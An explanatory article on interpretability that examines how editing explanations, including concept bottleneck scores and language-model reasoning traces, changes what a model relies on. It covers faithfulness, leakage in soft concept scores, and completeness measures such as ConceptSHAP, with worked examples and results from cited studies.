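# How Editing Explanations for Human Readers Can Change What a Model Relies On

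## What editing an explanation means and when it can change a model

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a knee x-ray, into an output, such as a grade of arthritis. Modern models do this through layers of numerical calculation that nobody can read directly, so developers, regulators and users often ask for an explanation of why the model gave that output. The explanation may be a list of named properties, each with a score, a label on one internal part of a neural network, or a passage of prose.

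People who work with explanations tend to want them tidier, with fewer properties, clearer names and readable prose. Such edits raise *legibility*, which is how easily a person, or a weaker model used in place of a person, can follow and check a system's stated reasons. The edits may or may not change the model's *reliance*, which is what its output actually depends on. Experiments can test whether a model relies on something by changing it and checking whether the output changes. *Faithfulness* is how closely the stated explanation matches the model's reliance.

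An explanation can be easy to read and still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge it would not need the explanation.

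### Inside the computation or afterwards

The effect of editing an explanation depends first on whether the model uses that explanation to compute its output. Some explanations are intermediate steps that the model computes from the input and then uses to compute the output. Concept scores, the activity of internal units, and the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers can all work this way. Editing one of these may change the output. Other explanations come from a separate process that runs alongside the model or after it, and editing them changes only the explanation.

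Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses a well-known explanation built from outside the model it explains. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple linear model to approximate its scores, found that the approximation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that two models can produce similar scores while using different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with those features. Deleting race from ProPublica's linear model would not have changed any COMPAS scores.

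Readers can't always tell from an explanation whether editing it would change the model's prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) discusses networks that predict a label and a set of named concepts from the same input, along two parallel branches. The concepts look like reasons for the label, but overwriting them doesn't change it because the label branch doesn't take them as input.

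Commercial language models work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, customers read a summary of the reasoning, which a different model writes and the thinking model never receives. The full reasoning is sent encrypted, and if a customer hides the summary, the server ignores any text typed into the empty field. OpenAI also provides summaries and withholds the raw text, according to its *Reasoning models* page. Making a summary clearer therefore doesn't affect the answer, but editing the raw *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its final answer, could.

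A language model produces each new word from all the text before it, so its reasoning trace is always available as an input, but experiments are needed to measure how much the answer relies on it, if at all. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, lookup puzzles of two to six steps built from invented words. They replaced one stated step with a different entity, cut the text off there and let the model continue. In 88.2% of cases, it gave the answer that the altered step implied. In a second test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at the written step with activations from a run in which that step came out differently. This changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at a random position. On these puzzles, most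 written steps were part of the computation, though the text edit gave a higher estimate than the activation test. An even smaller model reached only 54.8% on the activation test, and its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that answers to easier questions depended much less on the written reasoning. When they replaced the whole reasoning trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four yes-or-no tasks. A linear classifier could usually predict the final answer from the model's activations before the first word of reasoning. It did worst on logical deduction, one of the tasks where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most, which fits the idea that models rely more on the text when a task requires it. However,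 on a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing the reasoning with a misleading trace flipped more than half the answers in every model, even though the reasoning added little to accuracy there. So rewriting a trace can change the answer even when deleting it seems to have little effect.

These tests can mislead. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models received correct working with only the closing sentence changed to state a wrong answer, and they mostly followed that sentence. An experimenter who edits a trace and sees the answer change may therefore be measuring the effect of the closing sentence rather than the role of the steps. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene or hold back, found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but that neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Restoring the first half of the real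 reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. The paper concluded that the reasoning was "neither fully causal nor simply decorative", which seems a fair description of written reasoning in general.

Rudin proposes avoiding unfaithful explanations by building models that are interpretable by design and so provide their own. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. The concept bottleneck model illustrates why both views have merit.

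### The concept bottleneck model

A *concept* here is a property with a human name, such as "wing colour" or "bone spur". A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a fixed list of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores. It has two halves. The *concept encoder*, written *g*, takes the input *x* and returns one score per concept. The *label predictor*, written *f*, takes the scores and returns the label, so the whole model is

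prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

Koh and colleagues built one model that graded arthritis from knee x-rays by first scoring ten clinical concepts, and another that identified 200 bird species by first scoring 112 yes-or-no attributes. By design, the label predictor gets information about the image only through these scores.

Those scores can be soft or hard. A *soft* score is a real number, often a probability such as 0.83. A *hard* score is that number rounded to present or absent. The choice matters because a label predictor can treat soft scores of 0.55 and 0.98 quite differently, but both round to "present".

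The main attraction of the design is the *intervention*, in which a person corrects a concept score and the model updates its prediction. If the model gives "bone spur" a high score but a radiologist recognises the spur as an imaging artefact, she can overwrite the score and the label predictor will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by supplying true values from the annotations. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error on the x-ray task from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. An intervention affects only one case, but a reviewer can also change the model's behaviour on every case by editing the label predictor, for instance by removing the weight on a concept.

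There are three ways to train the two halves:

- In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts from inputs, and the label predictor separately learns to predict labels from the true concepts. They meet only when the model goes into use.
- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first. The label predictor then learns from the encoder's predicted scores, mistakes included.
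- In *joint* training, both learn at once, by minimising a single quantity:

total loss = λ × concept loss + task loss.

A loss is a number that measures error. The concept loss is large when the scores differ from the true concepts, the task loss is large when the label is wrong, and the weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts. At λ = 0, training does not push the scores to match the concepts they are named after, so the model is an ordinary network. As λ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

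Joint training lets the task loss reshape the scores, which can improve performance. On the birds, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of images, against 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for a standard network with no concept training. On the x-rays, the joint model slightly outperformed the standard one. But joint training can also make intervention less reliable. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. The label predictor had come to depend on something in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

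### Kinds of edit and their outcomes

In concept-based models, developers usually edit explanations by choosing which concepts the model uses, renaming them or deleting some. In ordinary neural networks, they can train internal units so that each responds to one recognisable thing. With language models, they can either reward readable reasoning during training or rewrite the reasoning after the model produces it.

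Renaming a concept can change a model's predictions, depending on how the model uses the name. In the x-ray model, the name is only a heading over a column of numbers, so changing "bone spur" to "osteophyte" in the display alters no prediction. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) describes a different design, which adds a bottleneck to an already trained network. In one version, a text encoder turns the concept's name into a list of numbers that defines a direction, and the score measures how far the image's own numbers point in that direction. Renaming the concept changes the direction, and so changes the score for every image.

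Editing an explanation can have three outcomes. The model may lose predictive signal and become less accurate. The signal may still reach the output by another route, so that accuracy holds up but the stated reasons cover less of what the model relies on. Or the edit may change only the explanation and leave the model's computation as it was.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, show the first two outcomes. The original network classified 70.1% of images correctly. When it was forced to work through 170 named concepts, accuracy fell to 52.0%. The concept list had low *completeness*, meaning that the concepts alone could recover only part of the model's accuracy. The researchers then added a second predictor that read the network's internal representation directly, which raised accuracy to 68.0%. About 16 of the 18 lost percentage points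 were thus recovered through a *side channel*, an unnamed path by which input information reaches the label without passing through the concepts. They report that this extra predictor changes the prediction mainly where the concepts give a wrong answer, and anyone can switch it off to see what the concepts do alone. They also accept that it may dominate when the concept list is poor. On a skin-lesion task, however, eight concepts were enough to nearly match the original network's accuracy.

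Rerouting can happen without a visible extra part. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept on the list records that. Training can then push information about spread into the score labelled "tumour grade". This is *leakage*, information in a concept score beyond what the concept's true value carries. A clinician who corrects the grade would also overwrite the hidden information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to grade.

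### Why the usual scores can miss it

Developers normally check a concept bottleneck model's task accuracy, which is how often the label is right, and its concept accuracy, which is how often the concept scores are right. Neither measures what the model relies on, so that can change without changing either figure.

Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models that scored alike but responded differently to corrected concepts. On a dataset of rendered 3D shapes, two jointly trained models differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Both scored 100% on concepts and on the task. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared each model's accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The model with λ = 0.1 matched that benchmark, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. In another pair, both models had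 96.5% task accuracy and their concept accuracy differed by 0.1 points, yet one fell 14 points short of the benchmark and the other did not fall short. The datasets are synthetic and the researchers picked the pairs for their matching scores, so the gaps are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But they show that a model can score well and still respond poorly to corrections. Koh and colleagues had already reached the same view after finding that two label predictors for x-rays had similar accuracy but responded quite differently to corrections.

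### Entropy and mutual information

Saying how much a score carries "beyond" its concept requires a unit, and information theory supplies one. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. As Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain, each halving of the remaining probability counts as one *bit* of information. For a quantity *X* whose outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

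*H*(*X*) = sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. *Mutual information* is how much the uncertainty about one thing falls, on average, when someone learns another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* given *X*).

It is zero when the two are unrelated. Take eight invented patients, four with severe arthritis and four with mild:

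| Bone spur | Arthritis | Patients | Soft score for "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | severe | 3 | 0.9 |
| present | mild | 1 | 0.6 |
| absent | severe | 1 | 0.4 |
| absent | mild | 3 | 0.1 |

Before any observation, severe and mild are equally likely, so the entropy of the label is 1 bit. Once a doctor knows whether a spur is present, one label is three times as likely as the other. The remaining entropy is 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25), or about 0.81 bits. The true concept therefore gives about 0.19 bits of information about the label.

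The soft scores in the last column all fall on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But each of the four values occurs with only one grade of arthritis, so the exact score determines the label and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. The extra 0.81 bits are leakage. Suppose a reviewer confirms the spur in the patient with the 0.6 and sets the score to 1. A label predictor that has learned to associate 0.9 with severe arthritis would probably predict severe arthritis for 1 too, so the reviewer's accurate edit would make a correct prediction wrong.

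Rounding the scores would remove the excess and bring the figure back to 0.19 bits. No label predictor could then recover the information lost in rounding. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, which *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) gives in its standard form: if *C* depends on *A* only through *B*, then *I*(*A*; *B*) is at least as large as *I*(*A*; *C*). Signal that an edit removes at the bottleneck can come back only from the input, either through a path that bypasses the named concepts or through the remaining scores, if retraining encodes it in them.

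## Measuring how much of a prediction a set of concepts carries

A reviewer who wants to delete a concept needs to know how much of the model's accuracy the remaining concepts can support. Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the *completeness score*, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They designed it for trained networks without a concept bottleneck, but the same calculation works for concept bottleneck models.

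### How the score works

The method splits a trained network in two at one of its inner layers. The lower part turns the input into activations, the numbers that layer produces. The upper part, *h*, turns the activations into a prediction. In an image network, the activations come in blocks, one for each patch of the image. One late layer of VGG-16, a widely used image network, has 49 blocks of 512 numbers, and each block describes a 164-by-164-pixel square.

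A concept is a direction in the space of these activations, written as a *concept vector* of length one. The method scores each patch on each concept by multiplying the patch's activations by the concept vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A high total means that the patch resembles the concept. Differences between low totals have no clear meaning, so Yeh and colleagues set every total below a threshold to zero. They then rescale each patch's vector of scores to a common length.

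The next step tests whether these scores are enough to reproduce the prediction. A learned function *g* converts the concept scores back into a full set of activations, which then go through the original, unchanged *h*. For *g* the researchers used a small neural network with 500 hidden units, trained so that the final prediction matches the correct label as often as possible. They could have trained a new classifier on the scores instead, but keeping *h* ties the result to the model under study and leaves less to train. The score is

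completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (model accuracy − chance accuracy).

It is 0 when the concepts do no better than guessing and 1 when they recover all of the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of x-rays correctly, where guessing between the two labels would get 50%. If the best accuracy from its ten concepts alone is 80%, completeness is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A reviewer then drops one concept to shorten the explanation, and the best accuracy from the other nine is 70%. Completeness falls to 0.20/0.40, or 0.50, so the explanation now covers half of the model's advantage over guessing instead of three quarters.

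### Why concepts need scoring as a set

Deleting a concept can reduce completeness by much more than this. Yeh and colleagues give an example based on XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns "yes" when an odd number of its inputs are "yes". In their example, a model outputs the XOR of *m* concepts, each independently present or absent with equal probability. Completeness is 1 with all *m* concepts, but it falls to 0 if a reviewer deletes any one of them, because the remaining concepts predict the output no better than chance.

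Testing the concepts one at a time would not show that they matter, because each concept alone also scores 0. An earlier method, TCAV, could also miss them. It measures whether a small step in a concept's direction raises the score for a class, and in an XOR the effect of one concept depends on all the others.

To divide credit within a set, the researchers propose *ConceptSHAP*. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the concepts one by one in a random order and recording how much completeness rises when a particular concept joins. Its ConceptSHAP value is the average rise over all possible orders. Writing η(*S*) for the completeness of a set *S*, the value for concept *i* is

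*s*ᵢ = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)].

This is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. The values add up to the completeness of the full set. Two concepts that add the same amount to every set get equal values. A concept that never adds anything gets zero. If a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two scores, so researchers can split a concept's value by class. Since *m* concepts form 2ᵐ sets, the researchers estimate the values by regression.

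A concept's ConceptSHAP value is its average contribution to completeness over all the orders in which concepts can be added, so it can differ from the drop in completeness when that concept is deleted. If a prediction is the XOR of ten concepts, completeness rises from 0 to 1 only when the last concept is added. Each concept is last in a tenth of the orders, so its value is 0.1, but deleting it lowers completeness by 1. If two concepts carry identical information and either is enough alone, each has a value of 0.5, but deleting one leaves completeness unchanged. A reviewer who plans to delete concepts should therefore recompute completeness for the set that will remain.

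### Finding concepts that people can recognise

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts. They train the concept vectors and *g* together so that the concepts predict the label as well as possible. Nothing in that objective makes the concepts recognisable. The paper proves that, under very strict conditions, the directions in which the activations vary most maximise a close relative of the completeness score, whether or not anyone can name them. The researchers therefore add a *regulariser*, an extra term in the training objective:

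*R* = λ₁ × (average similarity between each concept and its *K* closest patches) − λ₂ × (average similarity between different concepts).

The λ₁ term rewards a concept whose *K* closest patches all resemble it strongly, where *K* is half the average class size. The λ₂ term penalizes near-duplicate concepts. They recommend choosing large values of λ₁ and λ₂ that still leave completeness high, usually above 0.95. This is a sensible rule for edits in general, since it allows gains in legibility only as far as the concepts can still support the predictions.

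The researchers tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions. The 15 labels depended on only five of the shapes, through logical rules that included XOR. Each method had to find five concepts. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning then looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and named the shape they had in common. Eight students saw the concepts from each method.

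| Method | Correct shapes named, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common answer, out of 5 | Automated match with true shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal components | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE on image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |

ACE is an earlier method that groups similar pieces of images. Students who saw its concepts agreed with each other on an average of more than 4.6 of the five answers, but named only about three relevant shapes. Some methods found the same shape twice, or shapes that had nothing to do with the labels. So people can agree on what a set of concepts shows even when the set leaves out much of what determines the label. The study was small, and naming coloured shapes is far easier than understanding a model of real photographs.

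The researchers found 70 concepts in a network that classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, then removed near-duplicates to leave 53. One concept, grass texture, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. A reviewer tidying the explanation for "rabbit" might well delete grass as irrelevant to what a rabbit is, even though it helps to recover the model's predictions.

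They also studied a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, equivalent to about 89% accuracy. To check that the network responded to these concepts, they appended five typical snippets for one concept to every test review. The average score, where higher means more positive, was originally 0.516. It fell to 0.103 with snippets for concept 1, which contains direct attacks on the film, and to 0.364 with snippets for concept 2, which contains milder negative comments. Snippets for concepts 3 and 4 raised it to 0.594 and 0.678.

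Concept 2 nevertheless had a higher ConceptSHAP value (0.306) than concept 1 (0.280). The researchers suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. So the concept that moves the output most is not always the one that contributes most to completeness. The four values should in theory add up to 0.97 but add up to 0.90, so small differences between them may not mean much.

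### Completeness as information

The same idea has a definition in terms of mutual information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a concept set complete when

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0,

where *Y* is the label, *X* the input and *C* the true concepts. The expression is the amount of information that the input still gives about the label once the concepts are known. It equals *H*(*Y* given *C*) − *H*(*Y* given *C* and *X*). In the XOR example, deleting one concept raises it from zero to one bit.

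The eight invented arthritis patients from the previous section show how the two definitions differ. If the x-ray settles the grade, *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is the 0.81 bits left over once the bone spur is known, so the concept supplies only 19% of the information. But guessing "severe" only for patients with a spur gets six of the eight right. If the model gets all eight right and chance is 50%, completeness is 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. The accuracy version depends only on which label is more likely, while the information version also depends on how certain the prediction can be. The information version is therefore stricter, and it suits a doctor who acts on probabilities.

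It is also harder to estimate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tested information-based estimates of leakage, which have the same difficulty, and found that they varied with the classifier used. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, often produced negative estimates.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. Methods that generate concepts automatically still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues for tolerating some leakage.

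In the simplest case, neither version requires training a *g*. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, consider one yes-or-no concept *c* and one yes-or-no prediction *h*, both written as +1 or −1. They show that

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × sum over ℓ = +1, −1 of |average of *h* when *c* = ℓ| × Pr(*c* = ℓ).

Someone who knows only the concept does best by guessing the more common prediction in each group. If the predictions in a group average 0.5, three quarters of them are +1, so guessing +1 is right three quarters of the time. For a model that grades all eight patients correctly, the averages are 0.5 with a spur and −0.5 without, which gives an accuracy of 0.75, the same as counting. With several yes-or-no concepts, the same reasoning applies to each combination of values. But the 112 bird attributes from the previous section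 have far more combinations than any dataset could cover, so researchers have to learn *g* instead.

### How the score can mislead

Completeness compares the concepts' predictions with the labels. A reviewer usually wants to know what the model relies on, which may differ from what predicts the correct answer. In the x-ray example, the concepts get 80% of labels right and the model gets 90%. Depending on where the errors fall, the two could agree on anything from 70% to 90% of cases. Even at a completeness of 1, with both at 90%, they could disagree on as many as one case in five. Feng and colleagues therefore replace the labels with the model's own outputs. In their example of a model that decides on loans, whether a borrower later repaid has no bearing on whether the borrower's profession influenced the decision.

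A completeness score that uses the model's outputs can still count concepts that could support a prediction but play no part in it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, raise this problem for an information-based score, and it also applies to the accuracy version. They propose testing models with a side channel directly, by replacing the channel's contents with a value that does not depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was powerful enough to use them.

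The completeness score depends on how powerful *g* is. For an XOR of two concepts, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, which gives a completeness of 0.5. A small neural network gets all four right and scores 1. Their later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), recommends a flexible *g*. That is right for measuring how much the concepts could carry, but it can overstate how much a simple label predictor gets from them.

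Some papers use the name for a different calculation. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for networks that process graphs, reports the accuracy of a decision tree without subtracting chance. On a balanced task with four classes, guessing would score 0.25 instead of 0. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

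**A high completeness score does not mean that the concepts make sense.** In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built bottlenecks on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 60 random phrases from a dictionary gave 89.2% accuracy. Relevant concepts gave about 91%, and a linear classifier on the full image representation gave 94.6%. With that classifier as the reference and chance at 10%, completeness is 0.94 for the random phrases and 0.96 for the relevant concepts. The value for each phrase is computed from the same 512 numbers that represent the image, and enough of these values together preserve most of the information in those numbers, whatever the phrases mean. The gap was much wider on bird species, where random phrases gave 52.2% and the better set of relevant concepts gave 65.1%. Wang and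 Paschke recommend reporting how far meaningful concepts improve on random ones.

Accuracy cannot show whether a concept is coherent, so coherence needs a separate check. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for choosing a small set of concepts, measures whether the inputs that most strongly activate each concept have something describable in common.

Soft scores can inflate completeness through leakage. For the eight patients, completeness is 1 with the soft scores and 0.50 with the true concept. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found the same pattern in a real concept embedding model trained to recognise 200 bird species. This type of model gives each concept a vector of unnamed numbers as well as a score. The model identified 67.5% of images correctly. A linear classifier reached 52.2% using only the model's soft concept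 scores and 38.8% using only rounded scores. Chance is 0.5%, so completeness is 0.77 with soft scores and 0.57 with rounded ones.

The same audit shows that completeness depends on how the concepts are annotated. Researchers usually train on labels that are identical for every image of a species, and each species has its own combination. A lookup table could therefore map these labels to species without error, giving a completeness of 1. The original annotations instead record what one person saw in each image. The best classifier using these annotations of the same 112 concepts reached only 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues treat this figure as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy.

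### Using the score before and after an edit

A fair comparison holds everything except the edit constant. The test data, the layer, the chance level and the size of *g* should stay the same, and *g* needs retraining on the reduced set of concepts. The original model's accuracy should also stay in the denominator. The x-ray example shows why, if the developer retrains the model after the reviewer drops a concept:

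| After the edit | Model accuracy | Accuracy from the concepts | Completeness against the original model | Completeness against the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept was redundant | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Signal lost | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Signal rerouted | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the signal is lost, measuring completeness against the retrained model understates the damage, because that model has also become worse. Completeness against the original model is 0.50 whether the signal is lost or reaches the prediction by another route. The retrained model's accuracy distinguishes the two cases, because it falls only when the signal is lost. Retraining could also encode the missing signal in the soft scores of the remaining concepts, which would keep completeness high, so reviewers should also calculate completeness with rounded scores.

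Retraining *g* on the remaining concepts measures how well they could support a prediction. Reviewers can also test how the current model performs without the deleted concepts by removing them and leaving everything else unchanged. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Keeping only the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction gave 79.2% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for three chosen at random from those that supported the prediction. The random comparison is needed because any three concepts may preserve part of the signal.

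For larger edits, a curve is more useful than a single score. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) plots completeness as concepts are added, most important first. A reviewer can follow such a curve in reverse to see when removing concepts starts to lower completeness substantially. Researchers can also create incomplete sets on purpose. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and a set of animal concepts from 85 to 9, and uses a linear classifier on the true concepts to check how much predictive information they carry.

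The overall score can still hide serious damage to one class. With 50 equally common animals, an edit that makes one animal unrecognisable lowers overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. Yeh and colleagues define a version of completeness for each class, which would show the loss.

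## How soft concept scores carry information their names do not mention

Soft scores can inflate completeness because they record more than whether a concept is present. A concept encoder learns a boundary in the space of inputs, with the concept present on one side and absent on the other. The soft score depends on which side an input falls and on how far it lies from the boundary. The simplest encoder multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a total *t*. It then converts *t* into a probability:

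score = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ).

The total *t* is proportional to the signed distance from the boundary, and anyone with the soft score can recover it using *t* = ln(score / (1 − score)). Rounding the score to 0 or 1 discards the distance and keeps only the sign. The boundaries for different concepts usually have different orientations, so several soft scores together preserve part of the layout of the data. A label predictor can use that layout even where the layout is unrelated to the concepts.

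### An invented cancer example

In Parisini and colleagues' hypothetical cancer model, no concept records whether the cancer has spread, but the score for "high tumour grade" could still carry that information. As an invented example, the score among patients with high-grade tumours might be 0.90 if the cancer has not spread and 0.99 if it has, perhaps because tumours that have spread tend to look more abnormal under the microscope.

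Both scores round to "present" and they differ by only 0.09, but *t* is 2.2 for the first group and 4.6 for the second, so in *t* the two groups are slightly further from each other than the first group is from the boundary. A label predictor can easily learn to recommend surgery for scores between 0.5 and 0.95, and to add chemotherapy above 0.95.

Suppose the model gives a score of 0.40 to a patient whose tumour is high-grade but has not spread. A clinician spots the mistake and changes the score to 1.0. She is right about the grade, but in training only patients with metastases had scores that high, so her edit also signals metastasis and the model recommends chemotherapy. Entering 0.90 would have produced the right treatment, but she could not have known that from the concept's name.

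### Concepts that should carry nothing

Joint training can push information about the label into the scores, but leakage can also occur when the encoder never sees a label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s in the training or test data. The task was to predict whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every image, so a predictor given their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

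The researchers first trained the encoder on the two concepts, then froze it and trained a second network to predict odd or even from its scores. That network reached 69% accuracy on test images. The encoder's training images included no 4s or 5s, so its scores could hardly reflect how much a digit resembled one. But the scores varied with the general appearance of the images. The "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction along which the images differ most. An image's position along that direction alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

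In another experiment the concepts had no meaning. The researchers took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values. Each "concept" recorded which side of one boundary an image fell on. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs at predicting whether the digit was odd or even. A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%.

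| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores were better throughout, and their lead grew from 3 points to 14. Hard values also did much better than chance, because many yes-or-no facts about an image's position narrow down where it lies. A long list of concepts can therefore predict well even if none of them is relevant. This isn't leakage in the strict sense, since a correct hard value carries no information beyond the concept itself.

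The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. On a small synthetic task, the true values of three concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Soft scores for the same concepts gave 95.9%, close to the 99.3% that a network achieved from the raw features, because the encoder had passed on the original data almost unchanged. The small gap between those two figures therefore does not show that the concepts explain nearly everything about the label. Squashing the encoder's outputs into the range from 0 to 1 lowered the accuracy of the soft scores to 89.5%.

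### When a concept is missing

Leakage gets worse when the label depends on something that is not on the concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model received seven features computed from the numbers. They trained it jointly with scores for only two of the concepts, those for *x* and *y*.

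They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The true values of the *x* and *y* concepts give 0.875. Both concepts are positive in half of the "yes" cases, neither is positive in half of the "no" cases, and exactly one is positive in all the rest. A randomly chosen "yes" case and "no" case therefore tie a quarter of the time, and a tie counts as half a success, so the AUC is 1 − 0.25/2.

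The jointly trained model reached 0.999. It had no score for *z*, but its scores for *x* and *y* each predicted whether *z* was positive with an AUC of about 0.75. They also predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so a check of concept quality would have found little wrong. When the researchers gave the concept loss a large weight, the model became much less accurate, because it could use information about *z* only by encoding it in the other two scores.

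As a possible remedy, the researchers added a third, unnamed score, hoping that training would use it for the missing concept, *z*. Its AUC for *z* averaged 0.4 and varied by about 0.4 between runs, so it did not reliably capture *z*. In some runs it held information about *x* or *y* instead, and the two named scores still predicted *z* with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Joint training rewards correct labels regardless of which score the information comes from, so it does nothing to keep other information out of the named scores.

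Another remedy is to make the concept scores uncorrelated. A method called concept whitening does this, and Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the digits 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit was below 4. They aligned one dimension of the network with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". Most runs aligned only one dimension well, so they examined a run that passed all the method's checks. A small network could still identify any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

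Concept scores can pass correlation checks and still carry extra information for two reasons. First, the checks reduce each dimension to a single number, but in an image network a dimension is a whole grid of numbers, and later layers can use all of it. Second, zero correlation rules out only straight-line relationships. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, even though it determines the square.

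The final layer weighted the "is a 1" dimension at 0.874 and the "is a 2" dimension at 0.056, although both concepts matter equally to the label. A reviewer who wanted a shorter explanation might well delete "is a 2" because of its low weight.

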